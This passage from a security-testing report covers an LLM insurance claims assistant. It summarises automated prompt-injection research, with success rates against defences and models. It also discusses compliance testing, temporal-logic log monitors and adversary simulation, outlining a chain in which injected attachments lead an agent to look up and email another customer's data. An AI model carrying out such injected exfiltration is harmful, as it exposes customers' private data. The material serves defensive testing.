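*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect from information about the application, including its source code. The system reads the code of an agent's tools to find chains in which outside text could pass from one tool to another and reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. When the agent leaves the intended chain, the system uses traces to work out why and corrects the request. On 20 open-source applications running GPT-5.1, it confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 without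 the step that finds chains and 96 without the trace-guided corrections.

The figure of 63 is also the number of vulnerabilities in the full run that needed only one tool. Without the code analysis, the fuzzer seems to have searched only single tools, so the comparison reflects where it searched more than how persuasive its attacks were. Of the 365 attacks, 225 came from the user's own messages, which matters if strangers can use a hosted agent but much less if the user owns the computer. The claims assistant has only a few tools, so testers could work out most of its tool chains from the tool list and the diagram, without the source code.

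### What the defences looked like from each side

Zhang and colleagues also ran VeriGrey and the black-box fuzzer against four common defences, on 31 of the user tasks with GPT-4.1. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Goals achieved, black-box | Goals achieved, VeriGrey | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
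| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Delimiters around tool output | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Injection detector | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Tool filter | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request lowered VeriGrey's attack success by 4.5 points, but an owner who commissioned only the black-box test would conclude that this defence more than halves the risk. The injection detector lowered the success of both attacks further, but it also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

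The tool filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the software then blocks the rest. The filter reduced VeriGrey's advantage from 28.5 points to 4.6. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because the software enforces the filter even if the attacker knows about it. The comparison can't show how much of VeriGrey's advantage came from feedback, because the researchers didn't test the two features separately against the defences.

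A tool filter would do little to protect the insurer. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this defense fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of their test cases. The claims assistant has to propose payments to do its job, so its filter would leave the payment tool available to a fraudster.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

VeriGrey also worked on more recent models. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and gave VeriGrey up to 20 runs to rewrite each one. Only one of the original add-ons worked on each model. After rewriting, ten worked on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. This test compared the rewritten add-ons only with the originals, not with a black-box search, so the improvement can't be credited to feedback. A test on Google's coding agent Gemini CLI did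 include a black-box search. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals and the black-box search achieved six.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much attack success depends on the target model. Its attacker, PIMiner, had black-box access during the test, seeing only the agent's final output and whether the attack had succeeded. With ten tries at each of 30 AgentDojo cases, it succeeded in 93.3% of cases on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (excluding cases with images), 53.3% on GPT-5.1, 40.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3% (one case) on Claude Opus 4.5.

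PIMiner records which strategies worked against earlier targets and what it has found so far about the current one. On a second benchmark, these records raised attack success by 19.8 points with one attacking model and 17.8 with another. The gain came from experience, as the attacker received no documents about the target. A better method can therefore raise success by more than the 11 points that tool-call feedback added in VeriGrey.

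*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) comes closest to showing how knowledge and method interact. All the attackers knew the application's design, including its tools and prompt templates. Across 80 pairs of tasks and goals, the researchers varied whether the attacker could use the model's weights and whether it knew the user's exact task.

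Access to the weights didn't help. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a search that used the weights to choose individual tokens succeeded in about 23% of attempts. A search in which another language model wrote and revised ordinary sentences, without access to the weights, succeeded in about 45%. The search with more access did worse because its method was worse. In a smaller comparison, choosing tokens at random worked about as well as using the weights to choose them.

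Knowing the exact task helped the weaker attacking model but not the stronger one. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, those made for the exact task succeeded in 36.6% of attempts, about 26 points more than the 10.7% for a reusable injection developed on other examples. When GPT-5 wrote them, the rates were 44.6% for task-specific injections and 45.2% for the reusable one.

Against GPT-5, both kinds of injection succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. Within four independent attempts, the reusable injection worked at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the task-specific one. However, the reusable injection never worked in the travel environment, which was not used in the search. A strong attacker may not need to know the exact task, but may still need some experience with the kind of application.

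### Separating knowledge from method

An experiment on the value of documents should change only the documents and keep the attacker, target and number of attempts the same. QueryIPI nearly did this, but its search was designed around having the prompt. A better test would include at least one method that works well without documents. It would also compare a weak attacker with a strong one, because Hofer and colleagues found a large difference between them.

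It would also need more than two levels of knowledge. One group of attackers would get no documents, one would get outdated ones, one would get the current set, and one would get a plausible but false set of the same length. If the false documents help as much as the true ones, the benefit comes from having more material to write with. Debenedetti and colleagues tried wrong names to check for the same effect. Half of each group would see traces and half only replies, to separate the effect of the documents from that of the traces. The uninformed attackers should be allowed to use attempts to find out how the application works, as real outsiders do, and those attempts should count towards their total.

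The experimenters would have to list exactly what each attacker receives. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, is a good model. It describes its setting as black-box because the program that writes the attacks can't see inside the model, but it also states that this program receives the user's request, the surrounding content, an accepted answer and the criteria for checking the result. The test should also cover several target models and use the same rules for counting success, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did when it ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers.

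The attackers in these comparisons were all automated or used fixed texts. Human testers are harder to compare, because someone who has read the system prompt can't forget it. If the same person tests first without documents and then with them, the second result also reflects what they learned in the first round. Using separate teams avoids this, but teams differ in skill, so a client would need several with documents and several without to separate the effect of skill from the effect of the documents.

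An automated attacker can start afresh each time, so the insurer could run a small version of the experiment on a test copy of the claims assistant. The attacker would try to obtain a false payment with the documents, with traces, with both and with neither, several times each. Even if the documents made no difference to the automated attacker, they could still save human testers time.

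## Compliance analysis: from written requirements to testable claims

The documents that the insurer gives its testers describe how the claims assistant works and what it should do. A reviewer can use them to look for places where the application doesn't do what it should. To do this, the reviewer must turn each written requirement into a testable claim, which is a statement about the running application that a particular observation would prove false.

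Suppose the insurer's policy requires "appropriate human oversight" of payments. Almost any arrangement could count as appropriate, so no observation would clearly contradict the policy. A testable version is that no payment left the insurer between 1 September and 30 November unless a clerk had already approved it for the same amount, a claim that one exception would disprove.

### From a requirement to a claim

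The reviewer can get from the policy to the claim in six steps:

1. Record the exact wording of the requirement, its version and whether it binds the insurer.
2. Write down the harm it should prevent and whom it protects.
3. Find the control that should prevent this harm and the component that enforces it.
4. Describe an observation that would show that the control had failed.
5. Choose evidence that would contain this observation if the failure had happened.
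6. Write the claim, with its scope and period, and search the evidence for a counterexample.

Reviews often go wrong at step 5. A screenshot of the approval screen proves only that the screen exists. The approval system's log is little better for finding unapproved payments, because a payment that bypassed the system would leave no entry there. The reviewer should start from the bank's list of outgoing payments and look for an approval for each one. If the October records are missing, the result for October is "not tested".

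Some standards are already written with testing in mind. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of security requirements for AI systems. According to OWASP's *Preface* to a draft of it, reviewers should be able to check each requirement objectively through testing, inspection or audit. But even these requirements can omit a number that the tester needs. One is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", meaning that the keys an agent uses to identify itself to other systems should expire and change. An insurer that changed its keys every ten years would meet this requirement. The reviewer has to find a sensible interval in the insurer's policy, or propose one and explain the choice. If the interval is 90 days, the claim is that the payment service refuses any key older than that, and a tester can check it by presenting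 an older key.

### On paper, by design and in operation

Auditors separately assess a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would prevent the harm if it worked as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked that way throughout the period under review. Some controls have neither and exist only in documentation.

For example, the insurer's security manual might accurately describe how the output filter works, even though the filter is switched off. A developer may have disabled it because it was holding up genuine replies, and nobody switched it back on. Checking the live configuration would quickly reveal the problem.

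The permission check on payments is well designed because it enforces the 500-euro limit in code. A careful reviewer would still ask whether the code also limits the total per claim, because otherwise the model could propose 400 euros five times. A limit that existed only in the system prompt would be poorly designed, even if the prompt appeared in years of logs. It therefore makes sense to examine the design first and collect operating evidence only for controls that could work.

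The clerk's approval needs operating evidence because the control depends largely on what the clerk does. Showing the invoice beside the proposed amount is a sound design, but if the records show a clerk approving 60 proposals in four minutes, the clerk was not comparing invoices. The control works in operation if every payment on the bank's list has an earlier approval for the same amount and clerks reject the altered proposals that testers submit among the real ones.

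Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone do not prove that AI controls work. Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing and so benefits from this argument, but a document review would miss a fault like the disabled filter.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its cybersecurity and documentation duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

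The Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains as developers and users. The insurer is both, because it developed the claims assistant and uses it. The outside company that hosts the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and such providers have had separate duties since August 2025. They generally have to give documentation of the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it, so the reviewer should ask the insurer for its copy.

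| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Informing people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated text as artificial in a machine-readable way | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
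| Cybersecurity, technical documentation and automatic logging for high-risk systems | Providers | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product laws in Annex I |
| Human oversight and log-keeping for high-risk systems | Deployers | The same dates |

The transparency duties have some exceptions, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not change the duties' general starting date.

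When the high-risk duties apply, Article 15 will require systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Prompt injection fits this description. Providers will have to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The July regulation also covers high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. It confirms that a system meeting that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

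The claims assistant would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims for cracked phones. That could change if the insurer began using the assistant's notes to price health cover. Even then, a system already in service before the relevant date would fall under the high-risk rules only if its design changed significantly afterwards. The insurer can still use Article 15 as a benchmark, but the test report should label it voluntary. The benchmark would be fairly vague for now. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal duties into concrete processes, and work on those standards was still going on.

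The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to the reviewer, and it already applies whatever the system's risk category under the AI Act. The insurer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The model's host will normally be a processor, which handles the data on the insurer's behalf under a contract. The insurer must limit the data to what the purpose requires, delete it when it is no longer needed, secure it appropriately and be able to demonstrate all this. A reviewer could ask, for example, why the model receives a customer's whole claims history to answer a question about one phone. The GDPR also lists regular testing of security measures among the steps to consider. The AI Exchange, OWASP's guide to AI security, recommends technical controls that correspond to these duties, such as minimising data, keeping it for a short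 time and giving the model few privileges.

As a financial firm, the insurer probably also falls under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs how firms manage technology risks and requires some of them to undergo threat-led tests.

### Voluntary standards and the insurer's own rules

No law requires the insurer to follow ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI guidance or the OWASP standard, though a contract with a business partner could make any of them binding. The three also cover different subjects.

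ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers only this management system, so it can be evidence that someone is responsible for reviewing the claims assistant's permissions every quarter, but not that the permissions are right.

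NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is also mostly about process: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST's more concrete controls are in Special Publication 800-53, a general security catalogue that is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for a European insurer. In 2025 NIST began to adapt the catalogue to AI, including AI agents, through selections of controls called overlays. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, has separately interpreted the existing catalogue for agents. Its version of the access enforcement control requires a tool to check for itself that a request is valid and not rely on the permissions an agent claims to have. Its version of the developer testing control requires tests of every custom tool's authorisation checks and resistance to injection. Both requirements are easy to turn into claims about the payment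 tool.

The OWASP verification standard is the most useful of the three for a tester. It supplies technical requirements, 191 in version 1.0, and OWASP explicitly leaves governance to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. Its 12 chapters cover subjects including access control, memory, agents and logging. Beard's summary of the chapter on agents includes human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, limits on how long an agent may run and a way to stop it.

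Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for high-assurance settings. The claims assistant fits Level 2, but OWASP also mentions regulated industries under Level 3, and insurance is one. Level 2 seems reasonable because payments are capped at 500 euros, though the insurer should record its reasons for choosing that level. It should also cite the version number with each requirement, because requirement numbers can change between releases.

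The insurer's own policies are often the most specific source. They contain the 500-euro limit and the rule that no customer's claim data may reach another person. The GDPR requires appropriate security for that data, but only the insurer can decide that a customer's brother may not learn the status of a claim without written permission.

A reviewer also needs to know whether the insurer is acting as an application provider or an AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes separate audit steps for each. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* provide steps for checking whether the audit explicitly includes the AI functions and covers input and output validation. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* cover whether vendor contracts contain audit requirements and whether anyone regularly verifies where the data is. The insurer needs both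 lists because it built the application and buys the model.

### Comparing the documents with the running system

The reviewer starts with the system prompt because it is short. The prompt should come from the live application or a recent trace, since the copy in the project folder may be out of date. The reviewer then looks for each policy rule in the prompt. Some rules will be missing, and others may conflict with the prompt's instructions. For example, the policy may forbid discussing a claim with relatives while the prompt tells the model to help family members who write on a customer's behalf. Even a rule copied exactly into the prompt can be a finding if a breach would be serious and no code enforces the rule.

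For connectors, the standard is least privilege, which means that each part of the system gets only the access its task needs. The reviewer compares the permissions of the assistant's database account with those needed to handle small claims. This requires reading the database settings, because logs won't show a permission the account has never used, such as permission to delete claims. A permission unused for three months isn't necessarily excessive, since an annual task may need it.

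Where the check happens also matters. RAND's *Access Controls* recommends validating permissions on every request, confirming that the check happens in the correct place, and making sure that guessing a record's identifier doesn't give access to it. Claim numbers are often consecutive, so a customer with claim 10482 can guess that 10483 belongs to someone else. OWASP's AI Exchange advises against giving a generative model any direct control of access.

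Next, the reviewer compares the data-flow diagram with the calls the application actually makes. A month of network records lists every system it contacted. Suppose the list includes an error-tracking service that is missing from the diagram. The developers added it to investigate crashes, and it receives a copy of every prompt that fails, including customers' names and invoices. Even without an attack, personal data has been going to a company that the insurer's privacy team doesn't know about. The reviewer also looks into arrows on the diagram that have no matching calls. If the diagram shows every reply passing through the output filter, but the filter received nothing in November, this is the filter that the developer switched off.

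Keeping logs for too short or too long a time can break the rules. If the claims assistant were a high-risk system under the AI Act, the insurer would have to keep its logs for at least six months, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Deciding what to log is harder. OWASP's *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a working draft of the logging chapter, calls for recording details such as the time, user and model version, but not the text of prompts and responses by default. It allows logging the full text only after a security event such as a suspected injection, or with the user's consent and a documented legal basis. This conflicts with David C's advice to consider logging the model's full input and output.

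Both have a point. If the application saves the full text only after its detector raises an alarm, investigators will have no text from the attacks the detector missed. One possible compromise is to keep the basic details for a year and the full text for 30 days in a separate store that few people can open. The reviewer can test either period by asking for a record that should still exist and another that should be gone, including from the backups.

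### Checking the order of events

Many requirements concern the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example that an application must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. They write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and check them automatically against logs.

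The logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" (□) means something holds at every step from now on, and "eventually" (◇) means it holds at some step. "Until" (U) means one thing keeps holding up to the moment another happens, and that the other does happen.

For one payment proposal, let *a* mean "a clerk approves this proposal for this amount" and *p* mean "the bank pays this proposal". The rule that nothing goes out before approval is:

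(¬p U a) ∨ □¬p

In words, either the proposal stays unpaid until a clerk approves it, or nobody ever pays it. The second case covers proposals the clerk rejects.

Alamdari and colleagues' method, TRAC, divides the checking between two programs. A labeller examines each log entry and decides which of the events happened. A monitor then rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the log must satisfy. If the remaining rule becomes "true", the log has satisfied the rule for good, and if it becomes "false", no later event can repair the violation. Here is a log with a fault in it:

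| Log entry | Events | Remaining rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes 80 euros | None | Unchanged | Not violated or satisfied yet |
| A clerk opens the proposal | None | Unchanged | Not violated or satisfied yet |
| The bank pays 80 euros | *p* | False | Violated |
| The clerk approves 80 euros | *a* | False | Violated |

Someone who checked only at the end of the day would find a payment and an approval for the same amount and see nothing wrong. TRAC also outputs a "witness", the entries that led to the verdict, so the reviewer can go straight to the payment that came too early. If the clerk had approved the proposal before the bank paid it, the remaining rule would have become "true" at that point.

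The definition of *a* includes the amount because, if it meant only that a clerk had approved the proposal, the model could change 80 euros to 400 after the approval and the monitor would report no violation. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a formula can fail to capture what people meant by the original rule, and that writing one involves choosing what to monitor and whose interests to prioritise.

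Temporal logic also reveals requirements whose violation can't be shown from any log. Another of their examples is that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. An unpaid invoice from last March doesn't violate this, because it could still be paid tomorrow. The insurer has to add a deadline to make the requirement testable. For each valid invoice, the labeller could mark the claim "overdue" after 30 days, and the rule would require "not overdue" to hold until payment.

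Language models can also read a log and judge it, but Alamdari and colleagues found this less reliable. They collected logs from LLM agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments in three simulated environments, under rules the agents sometimes broke. Over 40 runs, TRAC with small models labelling the events identified violations more accurately than the largest models did when they judged whole logs. Giving the judging models the correct label for every event did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably keeping track of the sequence.

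In a separate test on artificial logs, the researchers varied the distance between two related events from one step to 1,000. With a simple rule, the smaller models began to make more errors at about ten steps and did little better than guessing at longer distances. Frontier models coped with the simple rule but got worse on a more complex one. Their accuracy on complex rules also fell as the number of rules rose from one to 20. Distances like these are realistic, since a clerk might approve a proposal two days and several thousand log entries after the model made it.

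The comparison assumes that the formal version of each rule is the right one, because the correct answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. The judges had no tools, and a current model that could write a short program to search the log might do much better. Alamdari and colleagues suggest studying monitors that language models write as code.

TRAC's verdicts are guaranteed only if the labels are perfect. This is realistic for the payment rule, because the approval and the payment are both database records and need no interpretation. An ordinary database query could check that rule just as well, but the logic becomes more useful when there are dozens of rules involving several events each. A rule about whether a reply revealed private information is harder, because someone or something has to interpret the reply. If a language model does the labelling, text that an attacker wrote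 may mislead it too.

The same system can run live and intervene when it predicts a violation, for example by making the model try again. This reduced violations in the simulated environments without a significant loss in task performance. If the insurer used it this way, the reviewer would have one more control to check.

### Three claims for the claims assistant

The insurer's rule that "no customer's claim data may reach another person" needs some interpretation before testing. Clerks have to read claims to do their jobs, and a customer may authorise a relative or a repair shop, so "another person" has to mean anyone without permission to see that claim. "Claim data" should include the fact that a claim exists, since even that could matter to a divorcing spouse.

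The reviewer can then write a claim for each place where the rule could fail:

| Place | Claim | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | For every incoming email, the search code and saved memory return claim data only from claims that the verified sender may see | A trace in which the model received a record or note from any other claim |
| Outgoing mail | Every email from the assistant contains claim data only from claims that all its recipients may see | A detail from one customer's claim in a message to someone without permission |
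| Logs | Only the four named members of the security team can read claim data in the logs, and the insurer deletes it after 30 days | Another account that can open the data, or a copy that still exists on day 31 |

Retrieval needs its own claim, even though it delivers data to the model and not to a person. Once another customer's record is in the model's input, only the model's behaviour and the output filter can keep it out of the reply. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists a control that applies the source data's access rules to retrieval. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* similarly recommends checking authorisation before retrieval and logging each access decision.

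A tester can try to disprove the retrieval claim with the two invented customers. One of them asks about the other's claim number by email, and the trace shows what the search returned. The tester should also send the same request straight to the search code, in case the model did not run the search. The word "verified" in the claim needs a separate test, because anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. If the application trusts that address, the search code will return the victim's records to a stranger even if it works correctly.

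The claim about outgoing mail can fail even when retrieval works perfectly. The assistant may find the right customer claim but send the answer to an address the customer gave up two years ago, or copy in everyone from the original message. To detect leaks, the tester puts a unique detail, such as a made-up serial number for the phone, into one invented customer claim and searches all mail to other people for it. An exact search will miss a paraphrase such as "a customer in Porto had the same problem", so the reviewer should also read a sample of replies.

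To check the logs, the reviewer searches every log store, including the error-tracking service that was missing from the diagram, for the same serial number. The reviewer lists the accounts that can open each copy and repeats the search after 30 days. The insurer can't search the model host's systems this way, so for any logs kept there it has only the contract and whatever audit evidence the host supplies. The reviewer should record that result as relying on the contract, separately from the tested results.

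Breaking one rule into several testable claims can leave some cases uncovered. To find them, the reviewer uses the data-flow diagram to list every route by which text leaves the application. In the claims assistant, one such route is the reference line on a bank transfer, which appears on the recipient's bank statement. If the model wrote that line, it could leak another customer's name, and the rule would need a fourth testable claim. But the insurer's software automatically fills in the insurance claim number, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the model cannot change it.

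### Compliance as a paper exercise

Many security testers regard compliance work as a paper exercise, with good reason. An organisation can collect policies, screenshots and signatures for every requirement and still have an application that pays out on a forged invoice. Alamdari and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that even legally required audits may produce only "superficial compliance" without clear standards and enforcement. Requirements also lag behind attacks, because somebody has to understand a problem before writing a rule about it.

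Much of this criticism applies to reviews that only examine documents. A signed policy is not enough evidence when the reviewer has to name the observation that would prove each claim false and then look for it. But better evidence can't help with a weakness that no requirement covers. If nobody wrote a rule about repeated small payments, the reviewer may never ask whether the model can propose five payments of 400 euros, whereas someone trying to steal money would quickly think of it.

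Requirements are still worth checking because they cover harms that a tester thinking like an attacker may never try to cause. A fraudster has no reason to find out whether the insurer deletes its logs on time. Nobody gains when the error-tracking service receives customers' invoices or the assistant emails a claim decision to an old address, so neither is an obvious goal for a simulated attack, but both could harm a customer and break the law. A tester who steals 400 euros may also stop there and never check where the application sends its failed prompts.

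Time is the more serious constraint. Checking all 191 OWASP requirements at only half an hour each would take about 12 working days, longer than a ten-day assessment. Some requirements don't apply to an insurer that trains no models, and others need only a quick look at the configuration. The reviewer has to choose among the rest, and it seems sensible to start with those where a failure would hurt a customer and nobody has yet looked at the running system.

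## Adversary simulation against a deployed application

An adversary simulation starts with a person who wants something from the application, whereas a compliance review starts with the insurer's rules and can miss a harm that no rule mentions.

Suppose the software that opens attachments for the claims assistant is out of date. An automated vulnerability scan would report the old version within minutes, but it wouldn't show whether it matters. A penetration tester would try to exploit it, then move on to the permission check, the search code and the output filter, and report every weakness found. In an adversary simulation, the testers would use the old software only if it brought them closer to their goal, such as reading another customer's claim. If an ordinary email got them there sooner, they might never touch it. The insurer would get a shorter list of flaws but would also learn how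 long the staff took to react.

### Building an attacker profile

An attacker profile states the attacker's motive, starting position, skill and budget, and the channels the attacker can write to.

The attacker's motive determines what counts as success. Someone looking for a former partner's new address needs one particular record and may keep trying for months. A gang that phones people and pretends to be their insurer can use anybody's record, so it will take whichever is easiest to get.

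The starting position is what the attacker has on the first day, such as an email address, a cheap phone policy or a clerk's login.

The channels matter most in an LLM application because text steers the model. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi et al., 2025) lists seven places where someone can attack an LLM agent: the system prompt, the user's prompt, the list of tools, the model's choice of tool, the values it fills in, the tool's output and the final response. Someone who emails the claims assistant can write to the user's prompt and, later, to a tool's output, because the claim record includes what the customer stated earlier. An attack that starts by editing the system prompt would need an insider.

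An attacker's skill is harder to estimate now that a language model can write the attacks, so the attacker profile should list the attacker's tools as well as their own ability. The budget should include attempts, time and money.

Here are three possible profiles for the claims assistant:

| | Fraudster | Data thief | Dishonest clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Payment for a false claim | Customer details for scam calls | Payments to a friend |
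| Starting position | A phone policy and an email address | A phone policy and an email address | A staff login |
| Can write to | Emails and attachments | Emails and attachments | Claim notes and the policy handbook |
| Skill and tools | Little skill, copied attacks | Some skill, an automated attack tool | Knows the work routine |
| Budget | A few emails | Dozens of emails over several weeks | Months, in small steps |

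The fraudster and the data thief start from the same place but test different controls. The fraudster has to get past both the clerk and the permission check on payments, while the data thief has to get past the search code and the output filter, with no clerk involved.

### Choosing techniques with MITRE ATLAS

Once the testers have a profile of the attacker, they need a list of what the attacker might try. MITRE ATLAS (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE alongside ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's purpose, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting data out), and a technique is a way of achieving it.

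For the data thief, testers could narrow the catalogue down as follows:

1. Keep the techniques that MITRE tags for generative or agentic AI, and drop those that apply only to systems that classify or score things.
2. Remove techniques that need access the thief doesn't have, such as changing the model's training data.
3. Arrange the rest in order, from getting in to getting the data out.
4. Decide which to try first, partly by how much evidence there is that each one works.

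This leaves a short chain that begins with indirect prompt injection, which MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* describes as a possible way to gain a foothold in the system. The thief may then try to learn which tools the model has. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, this can reveal what data the agent can reach and whether it can send email. Next, the thief uses a tool to collect the data. Finally, as MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes, the thief gets the agent to put sensitive information into a seemingly legitimate action, such as an email.

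Laying out the chain also shows where a defence would help most. The thief could word the attachment in countless ways, but every version has to end in a lookup of somebody else's claim. For this collection step, PromptRiskDB lists a control that makes tools inherit the permissions of the user who invoked them. MITRE's threat research centre used the same kind of mapping on the personal assistant OpenClaw to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (MITRE CTID, 2026).

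MITRE grades the evidence for each technique by maturity. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are "demonstrated", for exercises on realistic systems, and "realized", for attacks by real adversaries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the maturity filter as a way to prioritise threats. Starting with the higher grades is sensible, but the grades reflect what has become public, and a technique graded "feasible" may still work on this insurer. The catalogue changes monthly, so the test plan should record which version the testers used.

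### Threat-led testing in finance

European financial regulators have detailed rules for adversary simulation. The ECB and the EU's national central banks developed the TIBER-EU framework, which the ECB published in 2018 and later aligned with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Authorities adopt TIBER-EU voluntarily, but DORA, which has applied since January 2025, makes threat-led tests compulsory for selected firms. According to an ECB supervisory guide (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding. Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, normally requires tests at least every three years and requires them to be run on live production systems.

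The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The firm appoints a small control team, which proposes the business functions to test and the "flags", the objectives that the testers will try to reach.
2. An outside threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and what they could find out about it. This usually takes about four weeks.
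3. The head of the control team selects at least three attack scenarios. No more than one may lack a basis in known threats.
4. The testers, or red team, attack for at least 12 weeks. The defenders, or blue team, don't know about the test.
5. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them continue.
6. Afterwards, the defenders learn about the test and report which attack steps they detected, with the matching log entries. Both teams then replay the attack together.

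The exercise is kept secret because staff who expect a test are likely to be more alert than usual. If someone detects the attack, the control team can arrange for it to continue without revealing the exercise to everyone else.

Testers may receive help, called leg-ups, because real attackers have more time and no legal or ethical limits. The testers list possible leg-ups in their plan and report the ones they received. The ECB rules out handing over the flag or disabling security controls. It allows the firm to supply information at the start, which it calls a "grey box" approach, provided that an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information with more time and fewer scruples. In the ECB's experience, firms gain more from a test when they share more relevant information. A success after a leg-up still needs to be labelled as such, because it shows what an attacker could do from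 that point on but not whether one would get that far.

Most insurers don't have to do this. A non-life insurer must normally take part only if it has more than 1.5 billion euros in gross premiums and more than 10 billion in technical provisions (money set aside for future claims), and also exceeds at least one higher threshold, such as 3 billion in premiums. Authorities can exempt a firm above these limits or include one below them. The tests concentrate on critical or important functions, and handling claims for cracked phones is unlikely to be one. A large insurer might still have to consider the claims assistant if an attacker could use it to reach a more important system.

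### What carries over to an LLM application

The secrecy carries over easily. The clerk who reviews the claims assistant's payments and the security team that receives its alerts are the defenders, and neither should know when the test takes place. The replay carries over too. If the clerk approved a manipulated payment, the most useful thing to find out is what was on the screen at the time.

Leg-ups have to be adapted for an LLM application. In a company network, a leg-up might be a login on an internal computer. In the claims assistant, if no attachment has made the model look up another customer's claim after a week, the control team could let the testers send the lookup request straight to the search code, as if an injection had worked. If the code rejects the request, a control outside the model has worked. If it returns the record, the testers can then check whether the output filter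 would stop it. This is a practical way to follow OWASP's advice to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. Switching off the output filter would break the ECB's rule, because the filter is one of the controls under test.

There will be less threat intelligence than a bank is used to, because few prompt injection incidents are on public record. Some of the case studies that PromptRiskDB shows for the collection and tool-discovery techniques are exercises by security researchers. Criminals who use AI in their own attacks are better documented. Anthropic, for example, mapped 13,873 actions from malicious accounts to 482 ATT&CK techniques. This helps with the skill line of a profile, but it isn't evidence that anyone is planning to attack an insurance mailbox. The insurer's scenarios will therefore depend more on judgement, and the plan should make this clear.

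Another difference is that the outcome of an attack can vary randomly between attempts. A stolen password works until someone changes it, but the same attachment can fail once and succeed the next time. A single failed attempt therefore rules out very little, so the plan has to allow for repeated trials.

The full procedure would also cost far too much for an application that pays out 500 euros at a time. A team of two or three testers could run one scenario over a couple of weeks, with two people at the insurer aware of the test. They would learn less about what a patient attacker could do. The insurer should also ask about the testers' experience with language models. The Commission's regulation requires a team leader with five years' experience and names skills such as exploit development and social engineering, but it doesn't mention language models.

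### A scenario in six parts

A profile and a list of techniques still leave room for argument about whether an attack succeeded. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, reduce this problem by fixing six elements before anyone attacks. They write a scenario as

σ = ⟨A, s₀, P, g, C, O⟩

The table explains each element and fills it in for the data thief, who in this version can put hostile text only in an attachment.

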